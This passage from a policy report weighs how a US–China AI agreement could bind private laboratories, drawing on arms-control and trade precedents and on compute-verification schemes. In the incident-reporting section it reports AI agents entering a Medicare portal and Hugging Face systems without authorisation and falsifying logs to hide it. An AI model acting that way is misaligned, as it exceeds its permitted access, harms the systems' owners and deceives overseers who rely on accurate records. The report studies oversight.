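China can also put pressure on foreign companies. It has some 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). In October 2025 Beijing announced licence requirements for foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths, much like the American rule, but suspended them the following month under a trade truce. China is also a large customer, expected to provide about 20% of ASML's sales in 2026. Allied companies have so far been able to play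 one government's pressure off against the other's, but they could not do so if both governments wanted the same thing.

### Why allies might refuse

Allies already resent American rules about China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how the controls of October 2022 drew Japan and the Netherlands into the dispute against their will, and says that both still object to parts of them. It also warns that American allies are losing sight of how close the leading laboratories are to dangerous systems. The article opposes the controls altogether, but the allies' complaint is easy to understand, because the Dutch bore part of the cost of a policy that Washington designed.

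A bargain with Beijing would give U.S. allies a stronger grievance, since Washington would be asking them to stay behind in AI on terms it had agreed with their common rival. France rejected a similar request during the Cold War. It refused to sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, kept testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere until 1974, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992.

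Europeans also have a recent reason to want their own models. Lutnick's June 2026 order was aimed at foreigners, and Anthropic's European customers lost access to its best models for almost three weeks. IO+ presents Large 4 as a way to reduce this kind of dependence, particularly in computer security, where many closed models refuse to help.

European law gives the European Union another reason to insist on a say. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against American, Chinese and other companies that provide general-purpose models in Europe. It can demand documents, test a model, order the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, so its provider has extra duties and loses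 the exemptions for open models. Both estimates of Large 4's compute are above that level, though news.at could not find in Mistral's documents how the company classifies the model.

The Commission could therefore test a European model before or after release, and its test might resemble one that Washington and Beijing had agreed on. But it would have to justify its decisions under the Act, which does not let it withdraw a model because of a promise between two foreign governments. The Act also does not cover research and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission, like Lutnick, could not cap training.

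A government that rejects American demands cannot always protect its companies from them. When Washington restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the European Union updated a law to forbid European firms from complying. The French oil company Total left Iran anyway, because it depended on American banks and shareholders. Mistral, the French AI developer, depends at least as heavily on Nvidia. Washington could probably make Mistral comply even if Paris objected, but it would use up goodwill that it needs for inspections.

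### Proposals that include outsiders

Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The two governments would form an executive council, which could admit others later. Members of the coalition would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while countries that refused to join could face sanctions. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt a forbidden project.

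This plan is designed to address the catch-up problem, but it would require a lot from countries outside the bargain. It bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and Large 4 took 10 to 20 times that much. It also bans keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility, so inspectors would need access to small clusters in dozens of countries. Those governments would have to cooperate every day under rules they had little power to change. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join once they understand the danger. If states are not persuaded of the danger, the plan will have to rely mainly on sanctions.

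Belfield's proposal starts with America's allies. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. The United States and its allies would then train frontier models with companies in a joint project that would gradually absorb other projects. Allied governments would have a share in the result, which would give them a much better reason to restrain their own developers than a threat would.

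In Belfield's plan, the allies pool their efforts first and seek agreements with adversaries last. Beijing might then see the project as a bloc built to beat it, and race harder. Belfield also assumes that frontier training will soon cost more than any start-up can raise, and admits that better algorithms would weaken the case for the plan. Mistral's Large 4 is some evidence that the case is weak, since it came fairly close to the frontier with a few thousand chips.

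In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" that leading firms would join directly, alongside leading states. The cartel would set standards that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example through separate hardware. Members would gain access to lucrative markets, and companies that stayed out could lose it. Mistral might well accept such an offer. But the standards are meant to make military systems visible, and a laboratory could meet them while training a model of any size.

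Middle powers could also organise among themselves. In the more ambitious version of the Europe 2031 scenario, Europe triples its share of world compute to 15% by 2031, partly by using its position in the supply chain to obtain more American chips. If the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan acted together, they could in principle hold up the production of advanced chips for everyone, which would make them hard to leave out of a bargain. But Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for defence, so they are unlikely to use that power against Washington. More realistically, they could use it to demand a seat on a body like the council that Scher and colleagues propose.

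### When outsiders become parties

A short limit on training need not include developers in third countries. If American and Chinese laboratories paused for six months, Mistral would still be behind or roughly level at the end, and no other developer outside the two countries appears to be closer. The two governments could accept that, much as Washington and Moscow accepted the smaller arsenals of Britain and France in 1972.

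A rule on publishing weights would involve Mistral immediately. Its open model already matches Chinese ones on some computer security tests, and one untested release would undo the rule for everyone. The European Union or France would be the party to the bargain, and Mistral could only be bound by it. The United States and China would need European consent because European authorities are the ones who could stop Mistral from publishing weights.

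For suppliers, the bargain's terms matter more than its timing. The Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments could ignore an agreement about testing, but an agreement that tracked chips or changed who could buy them would need their cooperation from the start. The Gulf states have less independence for now, because they need American export licences to fill their data centres and Washington can attach conditions to those licences, but they will have more once the chips are installed.

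If an outsider needs about two years to catch up, a five-year freeze would fail before its halfway point unless the leading outsiders had joined by then. They would also know that they could demand more for joining with every year they waited.

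## Have agreements between governments bound private firms before?

Governments have made several agreements that only private companies could carry out, including ones on nerve gas, refrigerants and memory chips. The simplest legal model comes from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article VI was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted to leave room for business. A company may operate in space, but its government must authorise and continually supervise its activities, and is responsible for them to other governments. If a similar article covered AI, the US government would be as responsible to China for a forbidden training run at OpenAI as for one at the Pentagon.

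Responsibility does not give a government power over a company, so each country still needs its own licensing laws. Companies can also break those laws. In 2017 the American start-up Swarm Technologies asked the Federal Communications Commission to approve four satellites smaller than a paperback. The commission refused, fearing that nobody could track such small objects reliably, but Swarm launched them on an Indian rocket in January 2018. It later paid a penalty of $900,000 and stayed in business. A penalty of that size would be negligible for a laboratory that spends billions on a model.

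### Inspectors in private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies national licensing and supervision to a whole industry. Its members promised to destroy their chemical weapons and never make more. But many of the ingredients also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ballpoint-pen ink and can be turned into mustard gas in one step. So the members also agreed to open their civilian chemical plants to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

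The Chemical Weapons Convention reaches companies through their own governments. Under Article VI, quoted in OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), each member state must "make annual declarations regarding the relevant chemicals and facilities". Each government passes a law to get the information. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* explains that British companies and universities working with certain toxic chemicals must report what they do and let OPCW inspectors in. British officials deal with about 350 organisations a year. The duties increase with the danger and quantity of the chemical. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, a First World War gas now used in plastics, must declare it, and a plant that makes more than 200 tonnes is also open to inspection.

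By 2013 governments had declared 5,382 industrial sites in 80 countries. According to Diplomat Magazine's *The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) today* (2015), the OPCW completed its 3,000th industry inspection in August 2015, which works out at about 165 a year. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, reports that in 2024 the OPCW met its target of 200 industry inspections and carried out its 500th in China.

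If inspectors chose among the 5,382 sites at random, each would have a 3.7% chance of a visit in any year, or about one visit every 27 years. Even if a visit were certain to expose a violation, cheating for a year would be worth the risk unless the loss from discovery were at least about 26 times the gain. In practice, inspectors visit the most dangerous sites more often. More importantly, an ordinary chemical company has little to gain from making nerve gas and would risk losing its whole business and sending its managers to prison. An AI laboratory that hoped to build the world's best model in secret might gain a great deal, so inspections this rare would not deter it.

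Chemical companies also wanted the convention to work. They hosted trial inspections and advised the negotiators on how to protect trade secrets. They had a commercial reason to support it, because members had to stop trading some chemicals with countries that stayed out. The American manufacturers' association warned that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the Senate refused to ratify. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. But Congress weakened it at home by letting the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbidding inspectors to take samples out of the country.

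The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked well by the standards of arms control. Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents and have destroyed all of it, according to NACWC, India's authority for the convention. The known violators have been governments. Syria used chemical weapons after it joined, and Britain blamed Russia for the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not parties to the convention, but no party has withdrawn.

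Part of the explanation is that most armies did not much want chemical weapons. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* argues that states most readily give up weapons that are not especially valuable. It compares chemical weapons with nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible but too politically useful to abandon. Frontier AI, by contrast, is valuable to both armies and companies.

### The biological protocol that failed

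The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons did not provide for inspections. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to add them, and by 2001 they had a draft that would have required each government to declare certain laboratories and factories and accept visits to them. The Bush administration rejected the draft in July 2001. The other countries were unwilling to continue without the United States, and the talks collapsed.

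The American drug companies had opposed the visits. Their trade association, PhRMA, would accept an investigation when there was evidence of a violation, but not routine visits to companies that nobody suspected. A chemical company can show a visitor its tanks without revealing much, but the most valuable thing in a biotechnology plant may be a strain of microbe that a visitor could carry out on a sleeve. AI developers have the same problem, because a visitor could also take their model weights.

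The companies probably did not decide the outcome. The administration shared their worry about trade secrets and wanted to protect the Pentagon's research on defences against germ weapons. It also argued that visits would not catch cheats, because a plant can make vaccines one week and a weapon the next, then clean its equipment. PhRMA probably made it easier for the administration to refuse something it disliked for its own reasons. In CBW Magazine (2024), Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby write that an effective ban would still need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemicals, and that governments are unlikely to agree on them soon.

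### DuPont and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 went further than the chemical convention, because it phased out a product that companies were legally selling. Chlorofluorocarbons were used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam, but they destroyed the ozone layer. Governments first agreed to halve production by the end of the century. As evidence of the damage mounted, they moved to a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in developing ones. They could do this quickly because a two-thirds vote can tighten the limits on a chemical that the protocol already covers, and the new limit binds every member without new ratification.

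Roughly 20 companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter. DuPont had fought regulation for more than a decade, but in 1986 it began to support international limits, which would also restrain its European competitors. A law that applied only in the United States would have let those competitors take its customers. DuPont also expected to sell substitutes, though historians still argue about how far this expectation drove its decision. The limits did not threaten the company's survival because CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except access to their models.

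The negotiators used trade restrictions to deal with countries that stayed out. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members and later could not sell to them, and the ban extended to products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Suppose a country gains 5 by staying out but loses 1 in trade for each large economy that has joined. It will stay out if four have joined and join if six have. South Korea joined in 1992, partly to protect its exports. Taiwan could not join, because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it followed the timetable anyway to protect its own exports. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the protocol.

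Companies and smugglers did break the rules on CFCs. In the mid-1990s American drivers still needed the chemicals for old car air conditioners, and customs officers in Miami ranked CFCs second only to drugs among smuggled goods. Governments also paid producers to stop. In 1999 a fund set up by rich countries promised China $150 million to close its CFC factories.

Production in China continued anyway. In 2018 American government scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been about 25% higher in 2014–2016 than in the previous decade, although official figures showed almost no production anywhere. Researchers later used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace around half of the increase to eastern China, where small factories were using the chemical to make insulating foam. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and by 2019 emissions had returned to roughly their earlier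 level.

The treaty survived a serious violation because scientists could detect the violation without entering a factory. An unlicensed training run leaves no comparable trace in the air. The violation is also relevant to AI because it happened in a country whose central government had agreed to the ban and could punish offenders severely, but whose local officials had ignored or failed to notice them.

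### Two governments and the memory-chip makers

The closest precedent for a bargain over AI companies is the semiconductor agreement that the United States and Japan signed on 2 September 1986. By then Japanese companies dominated the market for DRAMs, the standard memory chips in computers. American chip makers accused them of dumping, or selling abroad below a fair price, and of keeping foreign chips out of Japan. Japan signed to avoid the heavy duties that the United States was about to impose.

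The text is reproduced in *Arrangement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the United States of America* (1986), from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization. Under it, Japan would monitor each company's costs and export prices to prevent dumping. To open its market, it would "impress upon" Japanese companies the need to take up foreign chips. The market-share target appeared only in a secret letter, which is reproduced in Irwin's *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996). In the letter, Japan recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would have slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years. Washington took this as a promise, but Tokyo denied that it was one.

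The agreement restricted the companies' prices in two ways. For sales to the United States, Japanese exporters signed contracts directly with the American Commerce Department. They reported their costs, and the department set a minimum price for each company every quarter. The two governments also agreed that if a company broke its contract, that would not in principle count as a failure of the agreement between them.

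For sales to other countries, the agreement depended on Japan's industry ministry, MITI, which had no legal power to set prices or cut output. It summoned the producers and asked them to stop dumping, and it published demand forecasts to hint at how much they should make. Producers were legally required only to report prices. According to GATT's *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988), a company that failed to do so faced a fine of up to 200,000 yen or six months' penal servitude for those responsible. But MITI also issued export licences, and after the agreement some applications took as long as three months.

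At first the companies did not do as MITI asked. They kept selling cheaply in Asia, and traders smuggled chips into the United States through Canada and Mexico. A car boot held about 25,000 chips, so a price gap of $2 would bring in an extra $50,000 per load. One of the least cooperative producers was reportedly the Japanese subsidiary of Texas Instruments, an American company. The CIA enticed sales agents of the Japanese firm Oki into a cheap deal in Hong Kong, and American negotiators then showed the invoices to the Japanese negotiators.

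In April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, choosing products made by the main chip companies. Irwin reports that the companies then followed MITI's instructions more closely and that some MITI officials were said to be secretly pleased. The tariffs had given the ministry an authority over the companies that it lacked in law. By November the US government was satisfied about prices, but the market-share target took longer to meet. The foreign share of Japan's chip market rose from 8.5% before the agreement to 20.2% at the end of 1992, a year late, and slipped to about 18% in 1993.

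Irwin worked for the White House's economic advisers, who were sceptical of the agreement, so he may be inclined to stress its drawbacks. But the official record supports much of his account, including the damage to economies outside the agreement. Hong Kong and Singapore complained to GATT of late deliveries and of prices up to 50% higher for some chips, and the European Community brought a formal case.

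Japan argued that it had only made requests, and that companies were limiting their exports in their own interest. The GATT panel rejected this in March 1988. It asked whether the companies had enough reason to comply and whether the scheme depended on the government, and concluded that the requests differed from a legal order in "form rather than substance". It therefore found that Japan had broken the rule against restricting exports, but it found no proof that Japan was favouring American chips in its own market. *Japan, U.S. to Discuss GATT Chip Ruling* (Los Angeles Times) reported that American officials insisted the ruling concerned how Japan had carried out the agreement, not the agreement itself. A year later Japan promised to collect export prices only after the goods had left, according to *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring* (Raghavan, 1989).

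The panel's reasoning applies equally well to AI. A government can bind companies without a statute if it has licences to grant, good information and a promise to keep. For example, OpenAI limited a launch two weeks after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic.

The agreement also enriched the companies it was meant to restrain. The price of a common DRAM chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 two years later, partly because of a boom in computers. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, calculates that Japanese firms made up about 90% of the memory producers that earned above-normal profits from the price floor, and judges that the agreement hurt American industry more than Japanese. American computer makers, which paid the higher prices, organised against the agreement in 1989 and got the price rules dropped when the two governments renewed it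 in 1991.

The agreement between the two governments restrained Japan's leading chip makers and also helped South Korean firms catch up. South Korea's share of world DRAM sales rose from 3% in 1987 to nearly 19% in 1991, while Japan's fell from nearly 80% to 57%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *A New Force in Chip Wars*. The price controls did not cover South Korean firms, and high prices made it easier for them to earn a profit while they were still learning. There were other causes too. Samsung and its South Korean rivals invested heavily and belonged to huge conglomerates, and their government paid for more than half of their joint research.

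### A pledge and the contractors

In September 2015, Obama and Xi promised only that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" commercial hacking. They set up regular talks but no inspections. The American security company FireEye found that intrusions by suspected Chinese groups had fallen by about 90% in the two years to June 2016.

The pledge cannot explain all of the fall in intrusions, because the fall began in mid-2014, before the pledge was made. The United States had charged five Chinese army officers with hacking that May. Xi was also reorganising the army and suppressing corruption, which would have hurt officers who hacked companies for private gain. And FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so a shift to better-hidden attacks would also have lowered its count.

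Much of the hacking then passed from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and to private contractors. In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three men connected with Boyusec, a security firm in Guangzhou, with stealing from companies including Siemens. The indictment did not mention the Chinese government, although researchers had already linked Boyusec to the ministry. A year later prosecutors charged two men who worked for another Chinese company with running a global hacking campaign on the ministry's behalf, but Beijing denied involvement.

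A government's promise not to "knowingly support" an activity is very hard to enforce when contractors carry it out, because the accuser has to prove what officials knew. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty would not allow a government to plead ignorance of what its firms did. If a government accepted the same responsibility for AI, any violation by one of its laboratories would count as its own, whether it had ordered the violation or failed to notice it.

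### William Shearer goes to Geneva

Companies can also try to stop an agreement before anyone signs it. In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to limit cruisers, after an earlier treaty had limited battleships. Three American shipbuilding companies sent a publicist, William Shearer, who entertained reporters, supplied them with figures and stirred up suspicion of the British. The conference failed after six weeks. In 1929 Congress authorised 15 new cruisers.

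The public learned about Shearer that year because he sued the shipbuilders. They had paid him about $50,000 over several years, and he claimed they owed him $250,000 more. President Hoover denounced them and the Senate investigated. Shearer took credit for wrecking the conference, but he had a reason to exaggerate his role because he was seeking more money for his work.

The three governments disagreed enough for the talks to fail without him. Britain wanted about 70 cruisers, most of them small, to protect its trade routes. The United States wanted a lower total tonnage and the freedom to build large cruisers with eight-inch guns. The governments had not settled this difference beforehand, and they sent admirals who cared a great deal about it. Lord Cecil, one of the British delegates, resigned from the cabinet over the failure and blamed his own colleagues.

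In 1930 the same three powers agreed on cruisers in London, even though the shipyards still wanted orders. Hoover and the British prime minister had held preliminary talks themselves. The scandal may have helped by discrediting the shipyards, but the simplest explanation is that the two leaders now wanted a treaty and were willing to overrule their navies. Shearer probably worsened relations that were already bad at the earlier talks. AI companies have far more money to spend on politics than the shipbuilders gave Shearer, and governments need the companies' advice on what the technology can do.

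### What the cases have in common

| Agreement | Companies that had to obey | How the duty reached them | Main difference in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | Every private space operator | Government licences | Others can see a launch but not a training run |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Owners of some 5,000 sites | National laws and international inspections | Chemical firms did not need to sell weapons |
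| Montreal Protocol | About 20 large producers and many users | National limits and trade bans | Frontier models have no ready substitute |
| Semiconductor agreement | Japanese chip exporters | Contracts with Washington and pressure from MITI | Japan relied on the United States for its defence, and China does not |
| Obama–Xi pledge | An unknown number of contractors | Orders from Beijing, if any | Large data centres are easier to find than hackers |
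| Geneva conference (failed) | Naval shipyards | Governments would have ordered fewer ships | Laboratories have other customers besides the state |

Whether these agreements worked depended more on what they cost the companies than on how many companies they covered. The chemical convention covers thousands of sites and has few known violations by industry, while a handful of chip exporters ignored MITI for months. Chemical manufacturers gave up almost nothing they wanted to sell, and DuPont had a substitute for CFCs. In both cases, the large companies also preferred a rule that covered their foreign competitors.

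The successful agreements probably make binding private firms look easier than it is. Governments tend to sign agreements that their industries can tolerate, so few signed agreements would have ruined a leading company. The biological protocol and the Geneva conference both failed after industry objected, although the governments also had their own objections.

It is less clear that a limit on AI would be ruinous. MITI's production cuts raised chip makers' profits, and a joint halt to larger training runs could do something similar for AI developers. OpenAI uses much of its compute to serve customers, but it could still save a lot if no rival were training a better model, because it could keep selling the models it had. Those savings would last only as long as its lead. The Korean chip makers took about four years to win nearly a fifth of the memory market, and they had to build factories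 first. A follower in AI could move faster if it can download a recent model or rent chips that the leaders no longer need.

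## How could a US–China agreement be written to cover companies?

The United States and China have already agreed on a sentence about AI and nuclear weapons, a series of talks on AI, and a promise to warn each other about serious AI incidents. None of these limits what a company may build, but the promise of warnings still depends on companies, because a government can only warn about incidents it knows about.

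### What the two governments have agreed so far

In Lima in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, according to a White House statement quoted in Pravda's Slovak news report *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*. Both governments own their nuclear weapons, so they could promise to keep humans in control of them without involving any company.

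President Trump assigned the subject to his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. In Beijing in May 2026, Bessent announced talks on keeping advanced models away from non-state actors. He thought the talks were possible "because we are in the lead", as Avcioglu (2026) reports in *US can hold AI talks with China*. The first round took place in September as part of the trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

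Trump and Xi then met in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents, according to the fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists the same two commitments. The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry, however, said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

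In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release in the next round, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be useful preparation for a joint release test, but neither side would have to apply what it learned.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on something broader than the Lima statement. He said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and that a human should always be involved. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, published by Centrum.cz, notes that China's version mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems. It also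 raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. The understanding resembles one of the two restrictions that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for keeping, so a definition of human involvement would matter to companies that supply military AI.

It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. On the 24th, a caption in Caixin (2026), a Chinese business publication, still described it as due that month. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that it had happened. The leaders touched on the same subjects in Shenzhen, but their meeting lasted an hour and also covered other topics, from farm exports to Iran.

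### How a warning would travel

The channel for incidents comes closer than anything else in the record to placing a duty on companies. It has a precedent in a 1971 agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that risked an unauthorised nuclear explosion. Their armed forces held the weapons, so news of an accident would reach the capital through the chain of command, whereas news of an AI accident starts inside a company.

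Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. The domestic rules matter because a government can only share incidents it knows about. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent entered a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September.

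A duty to report incidents within 24 hours of discovery would be of limited use unless companies also had to monitor their agents, because a developer can take longer than the victim to notice an attack. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems on the 16th, but OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until the 20th, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If they had entered the records of a hospital in Shanghai instead, the 24 hours would not have started until OpenAI noticed.

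OpenAI would then have to tell Washington. No federal law seems to require a laboratory to report that its own agent has broken into someone else's computers, although the president could probably demand such reports under the Defense Production Act. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. The state's definition focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an agent reading hospital records might not qualify. China has strict deadlines for reporting cyber incidents, as short as an hour for the most important networks, but they were written for operators whose networks are attacked. If a Chinese model caused an incident in Ohio, its developer might not have to tell Beijing.

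Once Washington knew, officials would have to decide whether to tell Beijing. Triolo thinks a likely trigger for doing so would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, which would cover the Shanghai hospital case. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, Washington could stay silent about an agent that only read the records. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found no indication of which standard the governments had chosen.

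The last step is persuading the other government that an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would do this. A prompt warning would help. Suppose Beijing thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack, and Washington reports 80% of accidents before Beijing finds them but also sends a false warning of an accident to cover 10% of attacks. If a warning arrives first, the probability of an accident rises to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. If Beijing finds the intrusion without a warning, it falls to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.9), or 18%.

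A channel for Washington to warn Beijing could itself make a crisis worse. Once Beijing expects warnings, it will take silence as a sign of guilt, even if Washington is silent only because a company took three months to report. The channel is therefore safe to open only if companies are required to report promptly.

A warning may also reveal information that companies would prefer to keep private, such as how a model escaped its controls. A laboratory will disclose less if it thinks the details will reach its Chinese competitors. Triolo expects how long the channel lasts to depend on how well the governments protect sensitive information. They could agree to share only the time and target of the activity and whether it had stopped.

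Beijing appears to want firm rules. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected the November round to discuss which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a side fails to report one. A penalty for failing to report would make Washington answerable for incidents OpenAI hides from it, giving Washington a strong reason to impose the missing reporting duty at home.

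Even then, the Australian case shows that a channel between Washington and Beijing could leave out the country affected. Australia is a US ally with other ways of hearing from Washington, but the same agent could have entered a system in Brazil or India, whose governments would also be outside the channel.

### Four ways to write a limit

A channel for warnings does not impose any limits, so an agreement to limit AI would need another way to cover companies. The main options differ in whose consent they require.

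| Design | Who must consent | Who must obey | How inspectors would find cheating | What could break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with licensing at home | Both governments and their legislatures, then other states | Every developer above the threshold | Monitored chips, inspections, interviews, whistleblowers | Hidden chips, better algorithms, withdrawal |
| Limits on chips and data centres | Both governments and those of the main suppliers | Chip makers and data centre owners | Serial numbers, power use, visits | Smuggled chips, a quarrel over chip exports |
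| Agreement among companies | The leading laboratories, with their governments' approval | The companies that sign | Outside evaluators and competitors | An antitrust suit, a company that refuses |
| State direction of laboratories | Both governments | One or a few state-run projects | Intelligence and negotiated visits | Fear of a secret weapons programme |

### A treaty with licensing at home

The most detailed draft treaty is the one Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which rules out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would also need approval for any run above 10²² FLOP and would have to accept monitoring. A run of 10²² FLOP costs only about $20,000, so university departments would have to apply too. People could keep using existing models.

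Under the draft, the United States and China would at first be the only members of the executive council, so that fewer parties have to approve changes to the agreement. The two countries could lower the training limit quickly as algorithms improved, but the council could deadlock whenever they disagreed.

To verify compliance, the members would first look for existing AI chips using compulsory declarations, sales records, power consumption, intelligence and surprise inspections, then gather them into monitored buildings. Inspectors would have continuous physical access and would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could do some of this work, allowing fewer visits and freer use of the chips.

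The draft also restricts research, since a better algorithm could make a permitted amount of compute dangerous. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. This is the hardest part to enforce because researchers can test ideas in small experiments that need no approval, whereas chips are physical objects with serial numbers. In the United States, a law restricting which algorithms scientists could study or publish would also face a First Amendment challenge.

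Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence could kill everyone. They expect the halt to last until researchers know how to control superintelligence, which could take decades. A reader who thinks the danger is smaller or further off has little reason to accept the same drawbacks.

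A looser treaty that limited training runs to 10²⁷ FLOP would not affect most AI developers at first. A run of that size costs about $2 billion, which perhaps five to ten companies could afford, and both governments could license those companies individually. But the limit would have to fall as algorithms improved, and would eventually cover universities as well.

### Limits on chips and data centres

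An agreement could regulate hardware instead of models. Nvidia and Huawei would report every advanced chip they sold, and data centre owners would declare where the chips were and let inspectors count them. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so inspectors would do most of their counting on those companies' premises.

Counting chips would be fairly easy at a declared site. If the owner of 100,000 chips had secretly moved 1% of them elsewhere, inspectors who looked for 300 randomly chosen serial numbers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

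Finding out what the chips are doing takes more work. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in which each chip occasionally saves a record of the weights it is working on, in a form its owner cannot alter. The developer keeps a log of the data and settings for each training run. Inspectors examine a sample of chips and check the records against the log, repeating short stretches of the training where necessary. If a forbidden run used 5% of the chips at a site, a random sample of 60 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

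Chip makers would have to build this into their products and convince both governments that nobody had left a back door. Training has also become harder to distinguish from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing attempts at a task, which looks a lot like answering customers. An inspector would need to check whether the weights changed afterwards.

Undeclared hardware is the larger weakness. On Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers have brought more than 20 times as much computing power into China as a 100-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need. Tracking new chips would not account for existing ones, so the agreement would have to begin with an amnesty for undeclared chips, or wait several years until they wore out or became obsolete.

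Washington and Beijing are fighting over the same hardware. The American rule of 16 November requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that China's commerce ministry sees the restrictions on remote access as an attempt to suppress Chinese AI. Beijing would presumably refuse to give inspectors a list of its chips if it thought Washington would use it to find China's suppliers.

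The two governments could trade inspections for chips. Beijing would declare its chips and open its data centres to inspectors, and Washington would license more chip sales to the sites they could visit. Unlike the other three agreements, this one would give Chinese companies something. But each sale would strengthen the country Washington was trying to restrain. Bessent also reported few Chinese orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China may buy, so Washington would have to offer better chips.

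### An agreement among the companies

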